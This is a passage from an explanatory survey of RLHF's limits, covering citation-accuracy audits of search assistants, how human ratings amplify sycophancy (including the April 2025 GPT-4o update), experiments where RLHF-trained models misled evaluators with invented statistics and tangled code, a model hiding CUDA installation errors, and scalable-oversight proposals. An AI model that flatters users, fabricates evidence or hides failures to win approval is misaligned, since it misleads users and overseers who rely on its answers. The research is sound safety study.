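Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations of four search assistants in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, one of the first such audits. On average, 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they were attached to, ranging from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat. Although Bing Chat's citations were the most accurate, they fully supported just 58.7% of its statements, while the share was 67.6% for NeevaAI, 68.7% for Perplexity and only 11.1% for YouChat.

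Later audits have used AI models as judges because there are far more citations to check. In August 2025, Venkit and colleagues ran 303 questions through nine configurations of public products. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models, including 11 leading commercial ones, in their own research agent.

| Audit | What it tested | Who judged | Citations that supported the claim |
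|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search products | People | 64–90% |
| Venkit and colleagues | Nine configurations of search and deep research products | GPT-5 | 31–79% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models in one research agent | An AI model | 39–77% |

The audits used different questions, judges and rules, so the table does not show that citations have become less accurate. In the 2025 audit, GPT-5's judgments had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgments. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, and counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. Both rules could lower the scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on another benchmark was much higher, at 78% for OpenAI's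 Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

A single run may also be a poor measure of a product. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that the earlier studies it reviews didn't examine whether a system cites the same sources when asked the same question again.

Comparisons within one audit are more informative. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on two models' search tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models made more mistakes because they had to combine more material. But more research doesn't always have this effect. In the 2025 audit, GPT-5's citations were accurate 79% of the time in deep research mode and 31% in ordinary web search.

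In the 2026 audit, at least 94% of each commercial model's links opened and at least 80% of its citations led to a page on the right topic, but as few as 39% supported the claim. Someone who only clicked a link and glanced at the page would find little wrong with most of these citations. They would have to read the source to discover that it didn't support the claim. Nakano and colleagues had warned that citations could make people trust WebGPT too much by making its answers look authoritative.

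## Why human ratings reward agreement and flattery

People may also rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. Suppose a father tells a chatbot that astronauts float on the Moon because it has no gravity, and asks for help explaining this to his daughter. One answer praises his explanation and builds on it, while another tells him that the Moon does have gravity. If he rates the answers himself, he may well prefer the first. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

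If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices will tend to score such answers slightly higher. Training a language model to maximize that score can then amplify the slight preference into a strong tendency to agree.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose that 52% of the time, labelers choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers score log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08 points, higher. If the KL penalty has strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.08/β). The table is for a fine-tuned model that agrees with the mistake 20% of the time before reinforcement learning.

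| β | Factor for the odds of agreeing | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 55 | 93% |

InstructGPT used the last of these settings, but 93% is a limit that a real run might not approach.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the mistake. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(*r*/β) over those answers, where *r* is the reward, *m*₀ the same average over the other answers, and *Z* the average over all of them. The ideal policy changes the share that agree by

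$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore rises only if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. If the starting model almost never endorses the mistake, *p* is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify.

When the penalty is strong, training favors the kind of answer with the higher average reward, but when it is weak, a few very high scores can decide the outcome, which is a form of overoptimization. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% are charming enough to score 2. If the model initially agrees with the mistake 20% of the time, the ideal policy agrees 14% of the time at β = 1 and 82% of the time at β = 0.2.

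Shapira and colleagues suggest that labelers might lean toward agreement because they prefer a supportive answer even when they know the user is wrong, or because they may share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, so the researchers conjecture that feedback collected this way makes models more sycophantic. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated responses in their own conversations, as chatbot users do when they click a thumbs-up button, whereas InstructGPT's labelers mostly ranked answers to customers' requests.

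The researchers tested how often finished reward models favor agreement, using questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-*n* sampling made answers more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The overall effect of training therefore depends on which kinds of question it includes.

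### Testing for sycophancy

OpenAI ran a small early test for sycophancy by giving WebGPT questions that assume a misconception. Nakano and colleagues took 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions, and wrote a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For example, the affirming question about carrots was how many a person should eat to see in the dark. The researchers fact-checked the answers of three WebGPT models, counting an answer as inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims.

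Accuracy was lower on affirming questions at every model size, but with only 20 questions of each type, a 15-percentage-point difference for any one model could easily be due to chance. The wording had no clear effect on whether answers endorsed the false belief, though larger models rejected it more consistently.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found much clearer signs of sycophancy in five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants praised poems, arguments and mathematical solutions more when users said they liked or had written them. When users challenged correct answers by asking "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. When a user credited a John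 Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, Claude 2 discussed it as Plath's, although it could identify Donne as the author.

To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as whether they were truthful, polite or in line with the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which response people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

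Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response people preferred, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. People also favored truthful responses, which conflicts with favoring agreement only when the user is wrong. A modest preference for agreement could therefore do little harm on most questions and still mislead the users who most need correcting.

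Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 misconceptions. For each one, they had a model write 4,096 responses that agreed with the user, and used a reward model to pick the most convincing. They then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to compare this sycophantic response with two truthful ones, a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", and a correction with an explanation. The sycophantic response scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time, partly because a bare correction offers the user so little. The correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time.

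Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they were judging answers to someone else's false belief. Their mistakes therefore show how persuasive a false answer can be, but not how much people enjoy being told they are right.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. With best-of-*n* sampling, assistants became less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues argued that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed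 it during training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy throughout the training of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results averaged across the models.

| Test | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
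| Agrees with the user's opinion (50% is neutral) | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging someone seeking advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during a later stage that used automatic checks as the reward, so that rise can't have come directly from human ratings.

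These results are strong evidence that sycophancy doesn't first appear during RLHF, at least in small open models. Human preferences could still be partly responsible. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so the open models could have learned sycophancy from them. Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophantic answers. In all three models, the preferred responses in the preference data activated this pattern more than the rejected ones did.

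The origin of sycophancy may also depend on its type. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt suggested an answer, every pretrained model gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable person's. But when a user simply objected to an answer the model had already given, pretrained models largely kept it. Every version with further training dropped its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from.

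That seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where pretrained models gave in most often. The difference may come from the objections used. Yang and colleagues escalated theirs from simple disagreement to claims of authority, reasons and citations, while the objection in Yao's test included no reason.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

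The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

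An example shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose a correction scores 0.3 points higher than an agreeing answer on the main signal and 0.5 points lower on users' ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the correction scores 0.14 points higher overall. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the correction scores 0.02 points lower overall, and training starts to favor agreement.

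OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward.

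OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company described its explanation as an early assessment. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

A later experiment supports the idea that users reward sycophancy even when it affects them badly. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes the experiment, in which Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford studied 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to apologize or make up. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic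 AI more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on their ratings would have made it more sycophantic.

### Remedies

If Shapira's conjecture is right, having someone other than the person who asked the question rate the answers would help reduce the bias in the comparisons. Collecting more ratings would help less, because averaging cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that checking for agreement among raters doesn't remove biases that come from shared working conditions.

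Yang and colleagues recommend starting earlier, with the data for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For their models, supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four datasets that most strongly activated the sycophancy pattern in each model came from supervised fine-tuning.

Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy:

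$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example where labelers chose agreement 52% of the time, the penalty is 0.08 points, the same as the advantage that agreeing answers had. It would return the policy to agreeing with the mistake 20% of the time, but no lower. Developers would also need a program that reliably detects both agreement and user mistakes. The policy could learn to exploit that program's errors, for instance by endorsing a mistaken belief indirectly.

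Written rules can help if they affect the reward. When Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, best-of-*n* sampling produced less sycophantic answers than with the ordinary reward model. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time when picking from 4,096 responses, while a perfect judge of truth would have had to do so only about 25% of the time. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. After the update, the company added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when users seem to like the model.

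Pushing too hard against agreement can make a model needlessly negative. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. More precise methods may reduce this tradeoff. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes an October 2026 study in which researchers found separate internal patterns for flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each with little effect on the other two.

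### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer models are less sycophantic on some tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 and 4 for two versions of GPT-5, where lower is better. In early trials, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*.

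How often chatbots side with users depends heavily on the questions. The Stanford researchers gave 11 models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 questions in which someone justifies manipulative, selfish or reckless behavior and asks for approval. According to БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* (November 2026), chatbots challenged the behavior in about nine cases out of ten. Some chatbots were more likely to agree in morally gray areas, such as telling a partner a white lie to avoid an argument.

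The Würzburg test used models at least a year old and put each question to them only once, so it can't show how current models behave when a user keeps pressing them. According to the same report, Google's newest Gemini model still misses the company's own target for sycophancy.

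## Errors that human evaluators do not notice

Oversight, meaning people's ability to judge what a model does and correct it, is limited by which errors evaluators can notice. If they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, their choices contain no information about which is correct, and training rewards whatever convinces them. This limit is more basic than a preference for flattery, because a rater who prefers a flattering answer may still know that it is wrong.

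### Quality, judgment and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The true reward measures what developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the judgment of an evaluator with limited time. The training reward is the score from a reward model or another automatic substitute that imitates evaluators.

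Overoptimization often makes the training reward diverge from human judgment. People can see that a summary ending in a plea for help is bad, and developers can discard the model that wrote it. An error that people also miss does more harm because no one rejects it. Such errors should be harder for training to produce, since they must both raise the automatic score and convince people whose reactions the model never sees.

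A little arithmetic shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose a share *c* of a model's answers are right, and evaluators approve right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. Their overall approval rate is

$$c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

If a fraction *c* of answers are right, and evaluators approve a fraction *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones, raising correctness by one percentage point raises overall approval by *a* − *b* points. Making wrong answers convincing enough to raise *b* by one point raises overall approval by 1 − *c* points. When half the answers are right, and evaluators approve 70% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, the first change adds 0.1 points of approval and the second adds 0.5. As wrong answers become more convincing, *b* approaches *a* and the incentive to be right shrinks, reaching zero when the two are equal.

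More comparisons help only if evaluators notice the difference between answers at least some of the time. In Xing's model of limited attention, the log odds of choosing an answer are η + *k*Δ, where Δ is how much better the answer is, *k* is how much of that difference the evaluator notices, and η covers everything else, such as format or a confident tone. Finding out which of two answers is better takes on the order of 1/(*k*Δ)² comparisons, so developers need a hundred times as many if evaluators notice a tenth as much of the difference.

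### An experiment on people's ability to spot errors

To look for this effect, Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already established the correct answer. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

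The researchers trained the reading model with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

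The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to the reading questions, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct judgments.

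| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in overall approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong outputs, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Rise in approval of wrong outputs (percentage points) | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
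| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance after RLHF. If about half the answers were right, they must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers counted "not sure" as disapproval, which affects the exact rates.

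Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. Readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049 for the rise in their error rate.

RLHF made errors in the outputs harder to find. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics.

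After RLHF, incorrect programs were more tangled, had fewer helper functions, and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the model's program after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators could easily find its error because the code was clearly organized.

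When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

The researchers also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Success at detecting planted deception may therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect unintentional errors.

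### How far the result extends

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test evaluators with different levels of ability. Three minutes is also very short for the reading task, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The programming reward came from two tests rather than human feedback, but it was a reasonable stand-in because its correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

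Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raised a more serious objection after examining the code. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding persuasive but had no way to check it. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage, which, according to GPT-4o, were not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions.

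When the policy can't find the answer and the reward model can't recognize it, training can improve little except the policy's persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained policies learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. They considered the missing text a major bug. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the paper never discusses the omission.

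Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the new model and prompts but again withheld part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore made the largest difference, but the new model or prompts mattered too.

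The original researchers told their critics that limited information was a deliberate and realistic part of the design. Real evaluators often don't have time to read a long source either. But the people in this experiment could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do.

The rerun covered only one of the three settings. It also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it can't show whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. A model's remaining errors can become harder to notice even as the model becomes more accurate.

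This objection applies less to the programming result. The program cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, although a limit of 384 tokens on the answers may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But programming was also the setting where the reward didn't come from people. The study is good evidence that training against a reward that misses errors can produce errors that people don't notice, but weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where the reward model usually has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

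### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Even careful evaluators with plenty of time can reward the wrong behavior if they don't see everything the model did. For example, a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyzed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

In their main example, an AI assistant has to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, the evaluator sees a success message whether or not the assistant added that command. If she sees nothing about CUDA, the assistant may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

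Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped installation 0. If half of all attempts succeed, leaving errors visible averages 0.5 points and hiding them averages 0. But suppose the evaluator believes an empty log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure and otherwise means the installation was skipped. She then values an empty log at −0.6, so hiding errors seems to average 2.7 points. In this example, RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors unless she put the chance of a hidden failure above about 83%.

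An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example, the installer produces no message when it succeeds, and the evaluator would rather not read a long log. But if she assumes that a missing message means the assistant skipped the task, RLHF trains the assistant to produce the long log anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting proving how much work he did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

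They proved that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their setting. Let *J* be a policy's true average return, and let *J*_obs be the average return that evaluators infer from what they see. The difference between the two is the average overestimate, *E*⁺, minus the average underestimate, *E*⁻:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The first policy then has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the second, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. It must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", and they call reducing underestimation at the expense of true performance "overjustification". Deception in this sense does not require intent, only that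 training systematically produces false beliefs.

The result also applies to direct preference optimization, because it learns from the same comparisons. The result assumes that evaluators are otherwise consistent, that what they see depends only on what happened, and that they don't know the policy they are evaluating. A person who knew exactly how often the assistant hid failures could account for that and judge it correctly, but developers collect feedback largely because they lack this knowledge.

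A reward model could take into account what evaluators can and can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four small test cases. It led to the best policy in three, while standard RLHF failed in all four. But some uncertainty about the reward can remain even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluators' beliefs. In the CUDA example, a success looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Comparisons therefore determine only the average value of the two cases, and a reward model could assign a very high value to the successes in which the assistant suppressed error messages.

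### Problems that better feedback can't remove

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sorted the known problems by where they arise. They called a problem tractable if developers could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a different method.

| Source of the problem | Tractable | Fundamental |
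|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Choosing good evaluators; their biases; sabotage; careless mistakes; missing information; biased data collection | People can't judge difficult tasks well; models can mislead them; good feedback is expensive; detailed feedback takes more effort |
| Reward model | Testing it is difficult and expensive | One person's values are hard to express as a reward; one reward can't represent a diverse society; a model can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels; optimization exploits its errors |
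| Policy | Training is unstable; attackers can exploit the policy; it inherits biases from pretraining; its answers become less varied | It can fail in new situations even after correct rewards; it may have an incentive to seek power |
| Training both models together | Each changes the data the other needs; fresh labels are costly, but too few lead to overfitting | None |

Casper and colleagues describe the division as soft, and several items could be classified either way. For instance, any system trained on limited examples can fail in new situations, so that limitation isn't specific to RLHF. They also acknowledge that the difficulty of representing a diverse society limits AI alignment in general.

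Their case for calling human judgment a fundamental problem is stronger. They cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, so more generous time limits would not necessarily have prevented the evaluators' errors in Wen and colleagues' experiment. People's abilities are also limited, while training continues to optimize for whatever they approve.

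Missing information counts as a tractable problem because developers can give evaluators everything the policy observed. This would expose a hidden error message, but if the full record runs to thousands of lines, evaluators may not have time to find it. Casper and colleagues note that limited attention can have the same effect as missing information.

Evaluators can overlook strengths as well as errors. Casper and colleagues point out that if evaluators miss the value of an excellent kind of action more than half the time, that action will lose most comparisons to a mediocre one.

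They concluded that developers should combine RLHF with other safety measures, preferably ones that don't fail for the same reasons.

### Is judging easier than producing?

The main reply to these concerns, which Jan Leike makes in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, is that people can often judge work they couldn't have produced. If a language model writes an entire code base, people will have trouble finding all the subtle bugs. But if another model points out a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

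Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives other examples. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a solution. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but an ordinary person can quickly tell whether the site works.

Evaluation is easy when people know what success looks like and can readily see failure, as when a wrong number in a Sudoku breaks a simple rule. A visitor to a website can tell whether a photograph loads, but not whether the site is leaking her password, so the same software can be easy to evaluate in one respect and very hard in another. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that for coding agents, checking solutions has become harder than producing them. Any automatic test captures only part of what the user intended, and training against the test widens the gap between what it measures and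 what the user wanted.

Leike's principle is also about relative difficulty, so finding an error in a program can be easier than writing it and still be too hard for the evaluator. The evaluator may know less than the system that produced the work, and training may already have removed the errors she would have noticed.

An evaluator could refuse to approve any answer she can't check and ask for a clearer one. This can work well when she is free to reject every answer, but in an ordinary comparison she only judges which of two answers is better. If she can't check either one, she can call it a tie or choose on some other basis, such as style.

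The advantage of judging can disappear quickly when the answers are long research reports. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that such a report can contain hundreds of claims and that checking just one can take hours. If a report has 200 claims and each takes two hours to check, checking them all takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks. At that rate, a labeler would need 20 working weeks to compare two reports, whereas WebGPT's labelers spent about ten minutes on a comparison.

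Checking a sample takes less time but can easily miss the errors. Suppose 10 of the 200 claims are wrong. A labeler who spends 20 hours checking 10 random claims has a 59% chance of finding no errors, even if she judges every claim she checks correctly.

Huang and colleagues found that even specialists make mistakes when checking reports about their own fields. The specialists had PhD-level expertise and had published peer-reviewed research in the area, and each chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among those the specialists checked. They made most of these hidden claims by inserting realistic errors, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

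The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of those claims contained errors, so the specialists must have missed between roughly a quarter and half of the errors. The reports' citations would not have solved the problem, because some claims combine several sources without citing any of them, and a cited paper can be outdated or cherry-picked.

Experts can also disagree about what counts as accurate. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked factual claims in AI news reporting had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A smaller group of experts settled the final labels.

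The specialists did much better when they had arguments to compare. Huang and colleagues had AI agents check the same claims. If an agent disagreed with the existing label, it submitted its evidence, and a specialist decided which case was stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. This supports Leike's argument, because deciding between two explanations is easier than searching the scientific literature alone. But the specialists also had several chances to reconsider each claim, and the agents had not been trained on the specialists' decisions. Such training would give the agents an incentive to be convincing as well as accurate.

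## Helping people judge answers they cannot check alone

Specialists in Huang and colleagues' study judged claims much better when they could compare competing arguments. Several proposals build on this idea by having an AI model help people find flaws in candidate answers, while people still decide which answers earn a reward. Researchers call this scalable oversight because the help should improve along with the models people judge.

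InstructGPT's labelers judged most answers just by reading them. WebGPT's and GopherCite's labelers could also check quotations, but the model they were judging had chosen those quotations, and both teams suggested debate between models as a remedy. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) lists open-ended question answering, such as that done by WebGPT and GopherCite, among the tasks that take too much effort and expertise to evaluate fully. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Jan Leike helped build InstructGPT and also worked on book summarization and critiques. Maja Trębacz worked on GopherCite and later on a model that criticizes code.

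### Using one model to help train the next

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, which works up to hard tasks in steps. Developers first train a model on a task that people can judge. That model then helps people evaluate the next model, which learns a harder task, and so on.

The main example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Labelers can't read a whole novel for every comparison, but helper models could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Labelers would then use these reports to judge the novel. The helper models would be trained with rewards based on people's judgments of earlier reports.

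Using helper models' reports to judge a novel works only if each report is easier to judge than the novel itself and the reports together cover everything that matters. If no helper checks the dialogue, for example, training can push it in any direction. Leike and colleagues also left open whether a helper's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next model.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a simple way to let people judge GPT-3's book summaries without reading the books. A program splits a book into short passages, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins the summaries into longer texts, which the model summarizes again, until one summary covers the whole book. Labelers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries at different levels of this process. They judged each summary only against the text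 the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's own summaries. Having labelers read the books would have cost over 50 times as much per label.

The researchers tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020, and two people read each book to judge the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but the model's summaries were much worse on average than the human-written ones.

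Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single step, because errors built up. If each round of summarizing keeps an important detail 80% of the time, three rounds keep it only 51% of the time. Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, which the model summarized as "her hand in marriage". The rest of the chapter shows that he was asking for a dance. A labeler one level up could trace the claim back to the passage, but would have little reason to doubt it. Splitting a book also makes it easy to lose a clue that becomes important only at the end, or a theme that appears in small hints throughout.

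The project also helped settle whether comparisons are better than equally careful demonstrations, a question Stiennon and colleagues had left open. The same trained labelers supplied both for short passages. A model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and about 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, and each comparison took a third as long to collect as a demonstration. With half as much data, the two approaches were about equal.

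### Critiques and false alarms

A helper can also just point out flaws. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human-written critiques, so it learned by imitation rather than from a reward. Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

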